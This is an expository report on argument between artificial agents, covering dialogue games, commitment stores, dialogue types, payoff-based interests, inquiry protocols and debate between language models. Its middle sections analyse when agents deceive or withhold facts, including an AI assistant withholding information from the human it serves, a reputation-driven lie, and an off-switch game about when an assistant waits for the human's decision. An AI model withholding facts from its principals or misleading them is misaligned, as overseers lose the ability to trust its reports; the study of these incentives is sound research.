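# Cooperative and adversarial argument between artificial agents

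## Arguments, agents and the types of dialogue

Artificial agents argue when they give one another reasons for and against a claim, rather than only passing data or orders. Suppose two programs, P and C, look after a server that has just failed. P reads an alarm from the disk's sensor and concludes that the disk is faulty. C keeps the server's log, which shows a reboot shortly before the alarm. A reboot makes this kind of sensor unreliable, so C does not accept P's diagnosis. If both programs exist only to get the server running again, each gains from hearing what the other knows. If P belongs to a firm that sells disks, P gains from the diagnosis whether or not it is right, and C has less reason to trust what P says. The same arguments are available in both cases, but the programs may present different ones in each.

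In computer science, an *agent* is a program with its own information and goals. *Dialogue Games in Multi-Agent Systems* (McBurney and Parsons, 2002) uses a fuller description from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, in which an agent sits in an environment, decides for itself what to do, takes account of other agents, reacts to events and pursues goals on its own initiative. Two or more interacting agents make up a *multi-agent system*. The paper's example is a network of flood monitors, each of which measures the water in its own district and can open a sluice there. Some actions need several monitors at once, and those monitors may first have to discuss whether and how to act. An agent may follow rules written by a programmer, or it may run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The basic definitions come from work on rule-based agents,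 whose beliefs are formulas that people can read.

### Arguments and what defeats them

In *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) give each agent a *knowledge base*, a set of logical formulas that represent its beliefs and may contradict one another. An *argument* is a pair (H, h), where h is the claim and H, its *support*, is a set of formulas from the knowledge base. H must be consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction, and h must follow from H in classical logic. H must also be minimal, meaning that h no longer follows if any one formula is removed from H.

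Four beliefs bear on the server. The sign ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if … then".

| Formula | Meaning | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| r | The server rebooted | 1 (strong) |
| r → ¬s | If the server rebooted, the sensor is not sound | 1 (strong) |
| s → f | If the sensor is sound, the disk is faulty | 1 (strong) |
| s | The sensor is sound | 2 (weaker) |

Both agents accept that the alarm went off, so if the sensor is sound, the disk is faulty. The disk argument, ({s, s → f}, f), supports the disputed claim f. The reboot argument, ({r, r → ¬s}, ¬s), concludes the negation of s, which is a premise of the disk argument. An argument *undercuts* another when it concludes the negation of one of the other's premises, so the reboot argument undercuts the disk argument.

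An undercut can fail, because the argument under attack may be stronger. Parsons and colleagues measure an argument's strength by its weakest premise. An argument's level is the number of the highest-numbered layer it draws on, and a lower level means a stronger argument. The disk argument needs s, so its level is 2, while the reboot argument draws only on layer 1. An argument *defends itself* against an undercut when it is strictly stronger than the argument that undercuts it, and here the disk argument is weaker. *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter, reports that the philosopher John Pollock defended the same weakest-link idea, and it lists rival measures, such as counting the uncertain steps in an argument or preferring the more specific of two arguments.

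Other arguments can defend an argument that cannot defend itself. A set of arguments defends an argument X if, for every undercut that X cannot withstand, the set contains an argument that undercuts the attacker and that the attacker cannot withstand. F(S) denotes all the arguments that a set S defends. F(∅) therefore contains the arguments that nothing undercuts and those that defend themselves against every undercut. Applying F to that result, and then to each new result, eventually adds no more arguments. The final set, called the least fixed point of F, contains the *acceptable* arguments, which are those that survive every counterargument that can be built from the knowledge base.

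The reboot argument enters in the first round. One of its undercuts concludes from s and r → ¬s that the server never rebooted, which amounts to trusting the sensor over the log. But every undercut uses s, so each has level 2 and fails to defeat the reboot argument. The disk argument could enter later only if something defeated the reboot argument, and nothing does. Since the knowledge base yields no other argument for f, f is not acceptable once both agents know all four facts and rules.

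This result depends heavily on how the beliefs are ranked. If all four formulas are in a single layer, the two arguments block each other, so neither f nor ¬s is acceptable. If s is in layer 1 and the rule about reboots is moved down to layer 2, the disk argument defends itself, which makes f acceptable. Two agents with identical beliefs and flawless logic can therefore disagree permanently if they rank those beliefs differently. Parsons and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both agents share one fixed ranking, an assumption they admit is very restrictive but keep for simplicity. Their ranking also does not depend on who is speaking, whereas the philosopher Douglas Walton's credibility function raises or lowers an argument's plausibility according to the speaker's standing.

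The defeat of f only removes P's reason for saying that the disk is broken. This knowledge base contains no argument for ¬f, and the disk may well be broken.

Writers on argument use "undercut" in two ways. For Pollock, an undercut attacks the step from premises to conclusion, not the premises themselves. For example, if an object looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if a red lamp is shining on it, the object still looks red, and its look no longer supports the conclusion. In the server example and the rest of this report, "undercut" has the sense that Parsons and colleagues give it.

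### Commitments, protocols and strategies

Before the dialogue begins, P holds only s and s → f, and C holds only r and r → ¬s. Nothing in P's knowledge base undercuts the disk argument, so f is acceptable to P. C has no argument about the disk in either direction. Neither agent reasons badly, but they need a dialogue to bring the four formulas together.

Each agent therefore has a second, public set of formulas, its *commitment store*, which records what it has asserted or accepted. Each can build arguments from its own beliefs and from the other's store. Parsons and colleagues allow four moves: an agent can assert something, accept something, challenge a claim (which calls for the argument behind it) or ask a question. Suppose P asserts f and, when C challenges it, asserts s and s → f. C replies with r and r → ¬s. All four formulas are now public, and an agent that judges f by them must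 give it up. If C had not disclosed r, P would have gone on asserting f in good faith, and neither commitment store would have revealed the error.

In that system an agent's commitments are always a subset of its beliefs, so agents cannot lie. Other systems drop this restriction. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose 1970 work made commitment stores a standard part of dialogue games, required a speaker to stay consistent with the store. He described the store as "a kind of persona of beliefs", which need not match what the speaker believes. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives the example of a guilty defendant who publicly maintains his innocence, and whose commitments are consistent even though he does not believe them.

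Prakken also separates two things that ordinary talk about "the rules of debate" runs together. A *protocol* is a function that takes the dialogue so far and returns the set of moves allowed next; when the set is empty, the dialogue is over. A *strategy* belongs to one participant and picks a single move whenever it is that participant's turn. After C's challenge, a protocol might let P either give its grounds or withdraw the claim. Whether P then gives its best grounds, gives selected ones or backs down is a matter of strategy, and strategy depends on what P wants. (Parsons and colleagues add conditions on how well an agent must be able to support a claim before asserting it, which restrict the agent's choice further.)

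In 1997 Prakken proposed sorting models of argument into four layers, and the definitions so far fit them well. The logical layer covers support and contradiction, the dialectical layer covers undercuts and acceptability, the procedural layer covers protocols, and the strategic layer covers the choice of moves. Changing the agents' goals does not affect the logical or dialectical layers.

### Six types of dialogue

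The parties' goals vary a good deal from one exchange to another. In their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, Walton and Erik Krabbe, another philosopher of argument, distinguished six basic types of dialogue by what the participants know at the start, their individual goals, and their joint goal. The table is based on theirs, which Walton and Macagno (2007) reprint in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*. The examples in the last column are new.

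| Type | Starting situation | Each party's goal | Goal of the dialogue | With the failed server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | Spread knowledge and reveal positions | P asks C whether the server rebooted |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find a proof or destroy one | More knowledge, and agreement | Neither agent has a diagnosis, and they pool their data |
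| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Persuade the other party | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | P defends f against C's doubts |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Get the most for oneself | Make a deal | The agents divide the cost of a new disk |
| Deliberation | A need to act | Influence the outcome | Reach a decision | Replace the disk now, or wait for the night |
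| Quarrel ("eristic" dialogue) | Conflict and antagonism | Strike at the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | A provisional accommodation in the relationship | Each agent blames the other in front of the operators |

The table has separate columns for the party's goal and the dialogue's goal because the two can differ. In a negotiation, each side wants the larger share, though both want a deal. Even in information-seeking, a party may be trying to hide what it knows, so the type of dialogue does not guarantee candour.

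The type of dialogue also determines what a commitment is. In persuasion it is a stand on whether something is true. In negotiation, Walton and Macagno explain, it is a concession of goods or services that invites a similar concession in return. In an inquiry, participants generally may not retract their commitments. Walton and Macagno give the example of a builder and a client whose contract does not say how deep the foundations of a house should go. The builder suggests two feet, and the client thinks five is closer to normal. The builder replies that he gave way over the steel girders, so it is the client's turn to give way. That concession has no bearing on how deep the foundations must be to support the house, though it would be a fair point in haggling over price. A sensible client asks instead about soil, building standards and earthquake risk. The negotiation shifts to information-seeking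 and resumes once they have the facts. Walton and Krabbe call the information-seeking dialogue *embedded* in the negotiation.

Dialogues normally mix these types, and Walton and Krabbe never claimed that their list was complete. Prakken notes that persuasion easily arises within the other types. For example, someone may ask for information, receive it, and then dispute whether the source is credible.

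Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2003), in *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, tried to make part of the typology exact by classifying dialogues according to what each of two parties believes about a proposition p beforehand. If one believes p and the other ¬p, they can try to persuade each other. If only one has a view, the other can seek information, and if neither has, they can inquire together. On the state of the sensor, one of P and C believes s and the other ¬s, so this scheme calls for persuasion. On the state of the disk, P believes f and C has no view, so the scheme calls for C to seek information from P. That seems wrong, since C has good reason to doubt whatever P replies. Prakken's account handles the case better, because it counts critical doubt as a point of view and lets an opponent contest f without asserting ¬f.

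### From formulas to prose

Argument came late to multi-agent systems. Designers had often coordinated their agents through auctions, which are simple and easy to analyse, but, as McBurney and Parsons point out, a bidder normally cannot give reasons for its bid. An early exception was Katia Sycara's Persuader of 1989, a program for labour negotiations that modelled the other side's beliefs and goals and could pick a threat to make it abandon one of them. A more general push came in 2000, when Chris Reed and Timothy Norman brought philosophers and computer scientists together at a symposium at Bonskeid House in Scotland to write a book, *Argumentation Machines*. According to Zukerman's review, the participants wrote it in a week.

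*Argument and Multi-Agent Systems* (Norman, Carbogim and colleagues, 2003), a chapter that Krabbe and Walton co-wrote, proposed an exchange between the study of argument and the study of multi-agent systems. The first had tools that interacting agents needed, and the second offered a way to implement and test theories of argument. Zukerman singles out the chapter's recurrent theme, that communication between agents should rest on commitments instead of beliefs. This was a criticism of the standard message language of the time, set by an industry body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Under that standard, an agent could send an "inform" message only if it believed the content. The receiver cannot look inside the sender to check what it believes, least of all if a rival firm wrote the sender, but it can check what the sender asserted and hold the sender to the duty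 of defending it. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that many modern approaches still define messages by publicly observable commitments for this kind of reason.

Engineers could inspect the commitments of older agents, but, as *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication between language-model agents, observes, fixed vocabularies and brittle parsers suited those agents poorly to open-ended tasks. A newer agent that runs on a language model can write in prose that the disk alarm points to a fault, and it can respond to an objection for which nobody wrote a formula. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, count this flexibility as the main gain, along with the nuance of prose and the labour saved on designing message formats. But engineers have no knowledge base to open, because whatever the model "believes"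 is spread over its numerical weights. Telling the model that the server rebooted affects its answers only while that sentence is in its input, and does not change the weights. The same prompt can also produce different replies, and nothing obliges the model to answer a challenge unless someone builds a protocol around it.

*The Consistency Illusion* (2026), a paper on debates between language models about clinical questions, finds that models can agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasoning. It attributes this to ordinary debate prompts, which let a model make vague claims or adopt another's answer without engaging with its evidence. The paper proposes that each model fill in labelled fields for its claim and its ground, and later for its stance toward a specific claim of another model. A model that disagrees must supply a ground of its own. This is close to a challenge rule in older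 dialogue games, except that the models fill the fields with prose.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, applied Prakken's system, including its commitment stores, to free-text debates. A language model classifies each sentence as a type of move and updates the stores. The researchers ran 192 debates on government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare, with 13 students and nine configurations of three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing its own. Crowdworkers also compared excerpts and judged which speaker argued more persuasively. The nine model configurations took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking. In the ranking by debate outcomes, a student came first, students held five of the top ten places, and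 the configuration the crowd had ranked first, a version of GPT-4o with several cooperating components and a database of arguments, came thirteenth.

Robinson and colleagues interpret the gap as one between rhetorical polish and logical strength, but their data support a weaker interpretation. The platform records which model concedes and never tests whether an argument is acceptable in the sense by which f was defeated. Each model decides for itself whether it has lost, so a stubborn debater with poor arguments can outrank a fair-minded one with good arguments. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest repeating the comparison with an independent adjudicator.

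## What makes an exchange cooperative or adversarial

An exchange can be adversarial because the parties want different outcomes, argue for different conclusions, or withhold information from each other. People tend not to distinguish these reasons. If P and C both want only to get the failed server running, P can still argue that the disk is faulty while C argues against it. If P's owner sells disks, P and C may both argue for a replacement but want different things from it. So for any exchange we need to establish whether the parties' interests agree (that is, whether they rank the possible outcomes alike), which side each has to argue, and whether each has to disclose what it knows.

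*Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality* (Stevens and Cohen, 2020) similarly distinguishes an adversarial attitude, the aim of winning, from an adversarial stance, a role such as proponent or opponent. An arguer can take either role without aiming to win. Even raising an objection does not require an opponent, since someone can object to an argument and immediately suggest how to repair it.

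### Interests as payoffs

Game theorists represent an agent's interests with *payoffs*, numbers that are higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose C decides whether to replace the disk. Each cell below gives P's payoff, then C's.

| Outcome | Common interest | Pure conflict | Mixed motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound disk kept | 3, 3 | 0, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Faulty disk replaced | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 |
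| Sound disk replaced | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Faulty disk kept | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

C's payoffs are the same in all three cases. Under common interest, P works for the same owner as C. Under pure conflict, P works for a saboteur and gains whenever C loses. Under mixed motives, P works for a disk seller, which earns money from a sale but loses a customer if the server stays broken. Here P and C both prefer to replace the disk if it is faulty, and disagree only if it is sound.

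The research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines pure common interest as a situation in which a rise in one agent's payoff always goes with a rise in the other's, and pure conflict as one in which it always goes with a fall. Mixed motives cover everything in between. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, and the vast majority of these contain some common interest. A third player makes pure conflict rarer still, because two of the three can usually gain by joining forces against the other. But this is a count of possible games, which may not come up equally often in practice.

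Agents have a common interest when they rank the possible outcomes alike, which takes more than wanting the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on how groups of AI agents can fail, contrasts two rivals for a prize only one can win with two teammates who win or lose together. The rivals' goals are symmetric, but each prefers a different winner. Human teammates rarely rank outcomes completely alike, since each may also want to score the winning point. Designers can more easily give artificial agents exactly the same goal, most obviously when one owner deploys them all. Agents with different owners can also come close to a common interest. For example, two self-driving cars both lose far more from a collision than either could gain by overtaking riskily.

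### Four hard cases

A team with a single goal may appoint a *devil's advocate*, an agent that argues against the team's plan regardless of what it believes. The agents then argue opposite sides but share the same interests. Stevens and Cohen compare the devil's advocate to a sparring partner, an ally whose punches may feel like an enemy's. They defend the role with research showing that people notice evidence for conclusions they like more readily than evidence against them, and that people reason better when they expect somebody to object. That defence depends on a human bias. A rule-based agent that searches its knowledge base for every undercut does not need an opponent to make it search, although it may need one that holds different facts.

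The role of devil's advocate also does not settle what the advocate should disclose. If the advocate finds a fact that ruins its own case, the team benefits from hearing it at once. A hearer who does not know about the role may mistake the objections for the advocate's real opinion. Terzian and Corbalán (2024), in *Diabolical devil's advocates and the weaponization of illocutionary force*, challenge the presumption that devil's advocacy is inherently beneficial and observe that it has a notorious reputation outside academic circles.

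Agents that bargain for different owners have mixed motives. Suppose a seller will take no less than 60 for a disk and a buyer will pay no more than 100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but a higher price gives the seller exactly what it takes from the buyer. Neither expects the other to reveal its limit, though the buyer may expect a true answer about the disk's capacity. The duty to disclose can therefore vary by topic within a single conversation.

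Separate rewards can give teammates who share a task a reason to work against each other. Suppose repairing the server is worth 10 each to P and C, with a bonus of 3 for the agent whose diagnosis led to the repair. There is time for one attempt. C thinks that P's diagnosis has an 80% chance of working and its own has 70%. Backing P's diagnosis is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to C, while arguing for its own is worth 0.7 × 13 = 9.1. C therefore has a reason to argue for the worse diagnosis and to keep quiet about whatever supports the better one. With a bonus of 1, C's own diagnosis would be worth only 7.7 to it, so C would do better to back P's.

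In a quarrel, P might tell the operators that C withheld the reboot record for an hour, and C might reply that P has raised three false alarms this month. Both statements may be true, so the agents can compete for the operators' trust and argue opposite sides without lying. Their hostility is a separate matter. The philosopher Trudy Govier, whose work Stevens and Cohen build on, distinguished the opposition in arguing for or against a claim from the rudeness and failure to listen that often accompany it. Politeness doesn't prove cooperation either, since an arguer can insist on civility to stop an opponent from arguing effectively.

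### What the agent that opens the dialogue believes and wants

Walton and Krabbe's six types of dialogue depend partly on what each party believes at the start. Cogan, Parsons and McBurney (2005) point out in *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?* that an agent deciding how to open a conversation cannot see what the other agent believes, so it has to rely on its own beliefs, its beliefs about the other's beliefs, and its own intentions. They vary all three for an agent A that addresses an agent B about a claim p, where "A believes p" means that A has an acceptable argument for p.

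This relaxes the conditions for the six familiar types. A can begin a persuasion if it believes p and wants B to believe p, even if B has no view or no wish to resolve the matter. A can begin an inquiry if it has no view on p, wants one, and believes that B has none either. B need not care about the answer, as long as it responds truthfully and cooperatively. Other combinations of belief and intention match none of the six types, and Cogan and colleagues add four new types, each with a protocol.

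| Type | What A believes and wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | A wants to see whether B believes p | A teacher checks that a student knows an answer |
| Query | A thinks B may have a view, and wants B's argument for it | A researcher asks a colleague why a conference matters, hoping for a stronger reason than their own |
| Query2 | A thinks B has no view yet, and wants to settle p jointly, though A may already have an opinion | Two researchers work out whether their idea makes a paper |
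| Query3 | A wants an argument for p, whatever either of them believes now | The same two look only for a case that it does |

In a Query, A challenges B's answer even if A could accept it immediately, because A wants B's reasons. A may use them later to choose a persuasive argument that B is less likely to undercut. An opponent preparing its case and a colleague trying to learn can therefore follow the same protocol. The preconditions specify what A wants to know or to make B believe, but not what A will do with the result, so they cannot replace an account of interests.

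A close relative of Query3 shows that agents can share an aim and argue the same side without wanting full disclosure. For example, a criminal lawyer and a defendant look together for arguments that the defendant is innocent, but the lawyer does not want to know everything the defendant knows.

### From opposed goals to deception

It is tempting to argue that opposed goals give agents a reason to deceive, so agents with opposed goals will deceive. Suppose the disk is sound and P works for the disk seller. The argument then needs at least these premises:

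1. P wants C to replace the disk, and C would not do so if it knew the truth.
2. What P says can change what C does.
3. P's gain from the sale exceeds its expected loss from being caught.
4. P is able to mislead C.
5. P is willing to mislead C.

Opposed goals establish only the first premise, and when motives are mixed they do not always establish even that. For example, if the disk were faulty, the truth would serve P's goals.

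*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who reports to a decision maker which of two equally likely states, 0 or 1, holds. The decision maker cannot check the report before acting. A "good" adviser shares the decision maker's preferences, while a "bad" one always wants the decision maker to lean towards 1. In one possible equilibrium, where neither party gains by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser's reports are unrelated to the true state and the decision maker ignores them, so a bad adviser gains nothing by lying.

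If the last report in their dealings does carry information, the good adviser reports honestly and the bad one always reports 1. When the adviser's evidence is right 90% of the time and the decision maker is 90% sure that the adviser is good, a report of 1 raises the probability of state 1 from 50% to about 83%. If the decision maker is only 50% sure, the probability rises to about 63%, and if the decision maker is certain that the adviser is bad, it stays at 50%. A known saboteur is therefore unlikely to deceive anyone. The disk seller's agent has a better chance, because its interests sometimes agree with C's, so C has some reason to listen.

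Roughly, a lie benefits the speaker on average only if (1 − d)G > dL, where G is the gain if the lie succeeds, L is the loss if the hearer catches it, and d is the chance of being caught. With a gain of 100 and a 20% chance of being caught, the loss must be below 400. Lost trust can be a large part of L. In Morris's model, a bad adviser who expects to be consulted again may give less biased advice at first, because a good reputation will make later advice more effective.

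An agent's ability and willingness to mislead others depend on the design of the agent and its channel. Where agents can assert only what they believe, as in the system of Parsons and colleagues, P cannot lie, though it can still leave things out. A designer can also build an agent that will not mislead others even when doing so would benefit it. C therefore needs to know more than P's goals to predict what P will do, but none of these constraints makes P trustworthy.

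### From shared goals to honesty

The opposite argument holds that agents with the same goal will be honest, because neither can gain from the other's mistakes. It has conditions of its own:

1. The speaker and the hearer rank outcomes alike.
2. The speaker expects the hearer to choose better when it knows more of the truth.
3. The speaker can convey what matters at an acceptable cost.
4. The hearer knows that they share a goal, so the speaker has no reputation to protect.

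Suppose P now makes the decision about the disk and C wants exactly what P wants. C knows about the reboot. It has also seen many disks of this model fail and is convinced that this one has failed too, but P gives that experience little weight. C expects P to reason badly if it hears about the reboot, and to conclude that the disk is sound instead of only dropping its argument that the disk is faulty. So C doesn't mention the reboot, because it expects this true fact to mislead P. If C is right about the disk, P makes the correct decision but goes on trusting a sensor that it should doubt. If C is wrong, P never learns the one fact that might have made it reconsider.

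This can happen even when the hearer reasons well. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who has the same preferences as a decision maker but starts with a different prior belief. The adviser can hide evidence but cannot falsify it. Suppose they have to set a cooling system for tomorrow's temperature. The decision maker expects 20 degrees, the adviser expects 24, and each gives a new forecast the same weight as its own prior. The adviser sees a forecast of 18. If the adviser reveals it, the decision maker will settle on 19, while the adviser now thinks 21 is right. If silence leaves the decision maker at 20, the adviser will prefer to say nothing, because 20 is closer to 21 than 19 is.

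A decision maker who understands this will suspect that a silent adviser is hiding a low forecast and will choose a setting below 20, which gives the adviser a reason to look for evidence it can show. The adviser also expects that evidence will tend to prove it right. For these reasons Che and Kartik conclude that a decision maker does best to choose an adviser whose opinion differs at least a little from its own, even though a like-minded adviser would hide nothing.

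Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show that an AI assistant with the same payoff as the human it helps can sometimes do best by withholding information. In one example, the human has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page would tell the human which is better and by how much, while a short summary tells only which is better. The model assumes that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, and the human picks it 98% of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93. With the manual, the human picks it only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and the average falls to 3.86, so the assistant should show the summary. The advantage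 is small and depends on this model of error, but Emmons and colleagues prove that some games of this kind exist however error-prone the model makes the human.

They call this interference rather than "deception", because a human who knows the assistant's policy becomes less certain without being misled. P can be misled when it does not know that C leaves out facts C considers misleading. Interference can also make up for the lack of a communication channel. In another example, the assistant knows which versions of a program will work on the human's machine but can only hide entries from a list, so it hides the versions that will not work. If it could send messages freely to a human who understood and used them well, it would not need to hide anything. But in practice, messages take time to read and can be misunderstood.

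A speaker sometimes consults a hearer less when the hearer is better informed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant that shares the human's payoff and can either act at once or wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off. In one version, giving the human more information makes the assistant wait less often.

Concern for its reputation can lead an agent to lie to another that wants the same thing. Suppose P has no connection with any disk seller, but C suspects that it might. P sees evidence that the disk is faulty. In Morris's model, reporting the fault would lower P's standing with C even if the disk turned out to be faulty, because a seller's agent would report faults more often than an honest one. P may therefore say the disk is sound so that C will trust it later on a decision that matters more. Knowing this, C has less reason to believe a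 report that the disk is sound. If P cares enough about later decisions, C learns nothing from the first report, even though P has useful evidence and both agents would gain if C could believe it.

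## Inquiry between agents that share a goal

Two agents that want the same answer but cannot reach it separately can combine what they know. In an inquiry, they exchange only what is relevant to the question instead of copying their whole knowledge bases, most of which may be irrelevant. Researchers have proved that agents in one rule-based system lose nothing by doing this. Experiments with language-model agents are much less encouraging.

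### Two kinds of inquiry

Walton and Krabbe said that an inquiry aims to find or destroy a proof, but did not define "proof" formally. Black's doctoral thesis, *A Generative Framework for Argumentation-Based Inquiry Dialogues* (2006), gives "proof" two meanings. In an *argument inquiry*, two agents try to build an argument for a claim. In a *warrant inquiry*, they also collect the counterarguments, and the counterarguments to those, to see whether the argument survives.

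Black had cancer care in mind, where a consultant may know which symptoms point to which disease but not have examined the patient, while a nurse knows the patient's symptoms but not what they mean. They can use an argument inquiry to build an argument for a diagnosis that neither could build alone, but they need a warrant inquiry to decide whether to trust it.

Black adapts the underlying logic from García and Simari. Arguments and levels work much as they do for Parsons and colleagues (a lower level is stronger), but every belief is either a fact, such as s, or a rule, such as s → f. Rules run only forwards, so an agent cannot use s → f and ¬f to conclude ¬s. A counterargument contradicts the claim of the whole argument or of some part of it, and *defeats* the argument if it is at least as strong as the part it contradicts.

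These arguments form a tree. An argument for the topic is at the root, and the arguments that defeat each argument are directly beneath it. An argument with nothing beneath it is undefeated. Any other argument is undefeated only if every argument directly beneath it is defeated. The root argument's claim is *warranted* if that argument is undefeated. García and Simari also restrict which arguments can follow others in a branch. For example, when a counterargument is only as strong as its target, the reply must be stronger than the counterargument. They wanted to prevent a claim from winning merely because more arguments of equal strength support it than oppose it.

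The agents take turns and have three moves:

- *Open* starts a dialogue. A warrant inquiry has a fact as its topic, and an argument inquiry has a rule whose conclusion the agents would like to establish. An argument inquiry also creates a *question store*, a list of the rule's premises and its conclusion.
- *Assert* presents an argument and adds its support to the speaker's commitment store.
- *Close* proposes to end the dialogue, which ends only when both agents close it one after the other.

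The protocol limits agents to relevant moves. In an argument inquiry, they can assert an argument only if it is for something in the question store and its support is not already public. In a warrant inquiry, an assertion must change the tree. Agents can open an argument inquiry inside another dialogue, but only on a rule that might supply something missing, and only once per rule.

Several moves may still be legal at once, and Black's *exhaustive strategy* picks one of them. An agent asserts an argument if it can build a legal one from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitment store. If it cannot, it opens an argument inquiry on a suitable rule that it believes. It moves to close the dialogue only if it can do neither. When several assertions or several openings qualify, the agent chooses between them using an arbitrary fixed numbering. Earlier inquiry systems had protocols but no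 such strategy, so nobody could prove how a dialogue would end.

### The failed server, move by move

For an inquiry, suppose we change the server example so that P has read the sensor and the log but knows nothing about how disks and sensors work, while C has the manuals but no access to the server. P believes s, that the sensor is sound (level 2), and r, that the server rebooted (level 1). C believes the rules s → f and r → ¬s (both level 1). On its own, neither agent can build an argument for or against a faulty disk, whereas P could already build the disk argument in the earlier version.

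| Move | Agent | What it does | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Opens a warrant inquiry about f | The tree is empty |
| 2 | C | Opens an argument inquiry on s → f | C knows no facts but has a rule for f; the question store is {s, f} |
| 3 | P | Asserts s | s is in the question store |
| 4 | C | Asserts ({s, s → f}, f) | The disk argument becomes the root, undefeated |
| 5 | P | Closes the argument inquiry | P has nothing new on s or f |
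| 6 | C | Closes the argument inquiry | The argument inquiry ends |
| 7 | P | Closes the warrant inquiry | P believes r, but r alone would not change the tree |
| 8 | C | Opens an argument inquiry on r → ¬s | The rule might yield a counterargument to s; the question store is {r, ¬s} |
| 9 | P | Asserts r | r is in the question store |
| 10 | C | Asserts ({r, r → ¬s}, ¬s) | The reboot argument, at level 1, defeats the disk argument at s, which is at level 2 |
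| 11 | P | Closes the argument inquiry | P has nothing new on r or ¬s |
| 12 | C | Closes the argument inquiry | The argument inquiry ends |
| 13 | P | Closes the warrant inquiry | P has nothing that would change the tree |
| 14 | C | Closes the warrant inquiry | The dialogue ends |

Nothing defeats the reboot argument, so the root is defeated and f is not warranted. A single agent with all four beliefs would reach the same conclusion. At move 7, P already has r, the fact that will defeat the disk argument, but P cannot know that r matters because it contradicts nothing until C supplies a rule. If one agent could end the dialogue alone, the inquiry would have stopped there with f warranted.

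### What Black proves

The benchmark for both kinds of inquiry is what a single agent could work out from Σ, the union of the two agents' belief sets Σ(P) and Σ(C). The outcome of an argument inquiry is the set of all arguments for the rule's conclusion that can be built from the two commitment stores. The outcome of a warrant inquiry is the root argument if it is undefeated, and otherwise nothing. Black proves four properties that hold when both agents follow the exhaustive strategy.

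| | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Argument inquiry on a rule with conclusion h | Σ yields every argument (H, h) in the outcome | When the dialogue has ended, every argument (H, h) that Σ yields is in the outcome |
| Warrant inquiry about h | If the dialogue ends with outcome (H, h), then (H, h) is undefeated at the root of the tree that Σ yields | If the dialogue ends with (H, h) at the root, and (H, h) is undefeated at the root of the tree that Σ yields, then the outcome is (H, h) |

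Soundness follows directly for an argument inquiry, because agents assert only what they believe and so the public record contains only beliefs from Σ. The other results depend on the strategy, under which neither agent closes while it has a useful move. When a dialogue ends, no useful moves remain, so every relevant rule has had an argument inquiry and the tree contains every argument that belongs in it. The agents therefore build the same tree that a single agent would build from Σ, starting from the same root. Black also proves that every such dialogue ends.

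A warrant inquiry is not fully complete, because its root is always the first argument for the topic that either agent asserts. Suppose P also hears the disk clicking and C knows that clicking means a fault. The sensor argument and the clicking argument for f both become public. If C starts with the rule about the sensor, the sensor argument becomes the root, and the inquiry ends without a warrant for f even though nothing contradicts the clicking argument.

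Under Black's second strategy, the *pruned tree strategy*, the agents leave out arguments that belong in the tree but would not change whether any other argument is defeated. Black proves that this strategy, too, is sound and complete for warrant inquiries, and it often produces smaller trees.

These proofs depend on four assumptions:

1. The agents are honest. They assert only arguments that they can build from their own beliefs and the other's commitments.
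2. They disclose everything relevant. Neither closes the dialogue while it has something to add.
3. They reason correctly. Each finds every argument that its information allows and recognises every counterargument.
4. They agree on how to rank beliefs. A belief at level 1 carries the same weight whichever agent contributes it.

Black questions the last assumption. A junior doctor may be very confident that a patient has a cyst, while an experienced oncologist is only fairly confident that the patient has cancer. Comparing their confidence levels alone would favour the junior doctor. Black considers the assumption reasonable when one agent holds only facts and the other only rules, as in the server example, because each is then the expert on its own material.

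Even if all four assumptions hold, the benchmark is the agents' combined beliefs, not the truth. If the log is wrong about the reboot, a sound and complete inquiry will lead P and C to a wrong verdict. And if Σ(P) and Σ(C) are the same set, the inquiry can warrant only what each agent could have established alone. Several copies of one language model given the same question are nearly in this situation.

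### Debate between cooperating language models

In the usual experiment, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own, often over several rounds. A majority vote then decides the group's answer. The models are told to find the right answer and have no conflicting interests.

A debate also uses much more computation than a single answer, so a gain over one model is weak evidence that debating helps. A better comparison is a vote among models that never communicate. An even better one lets each model reconsider its own answer as many times as it would have spoken in a debate.

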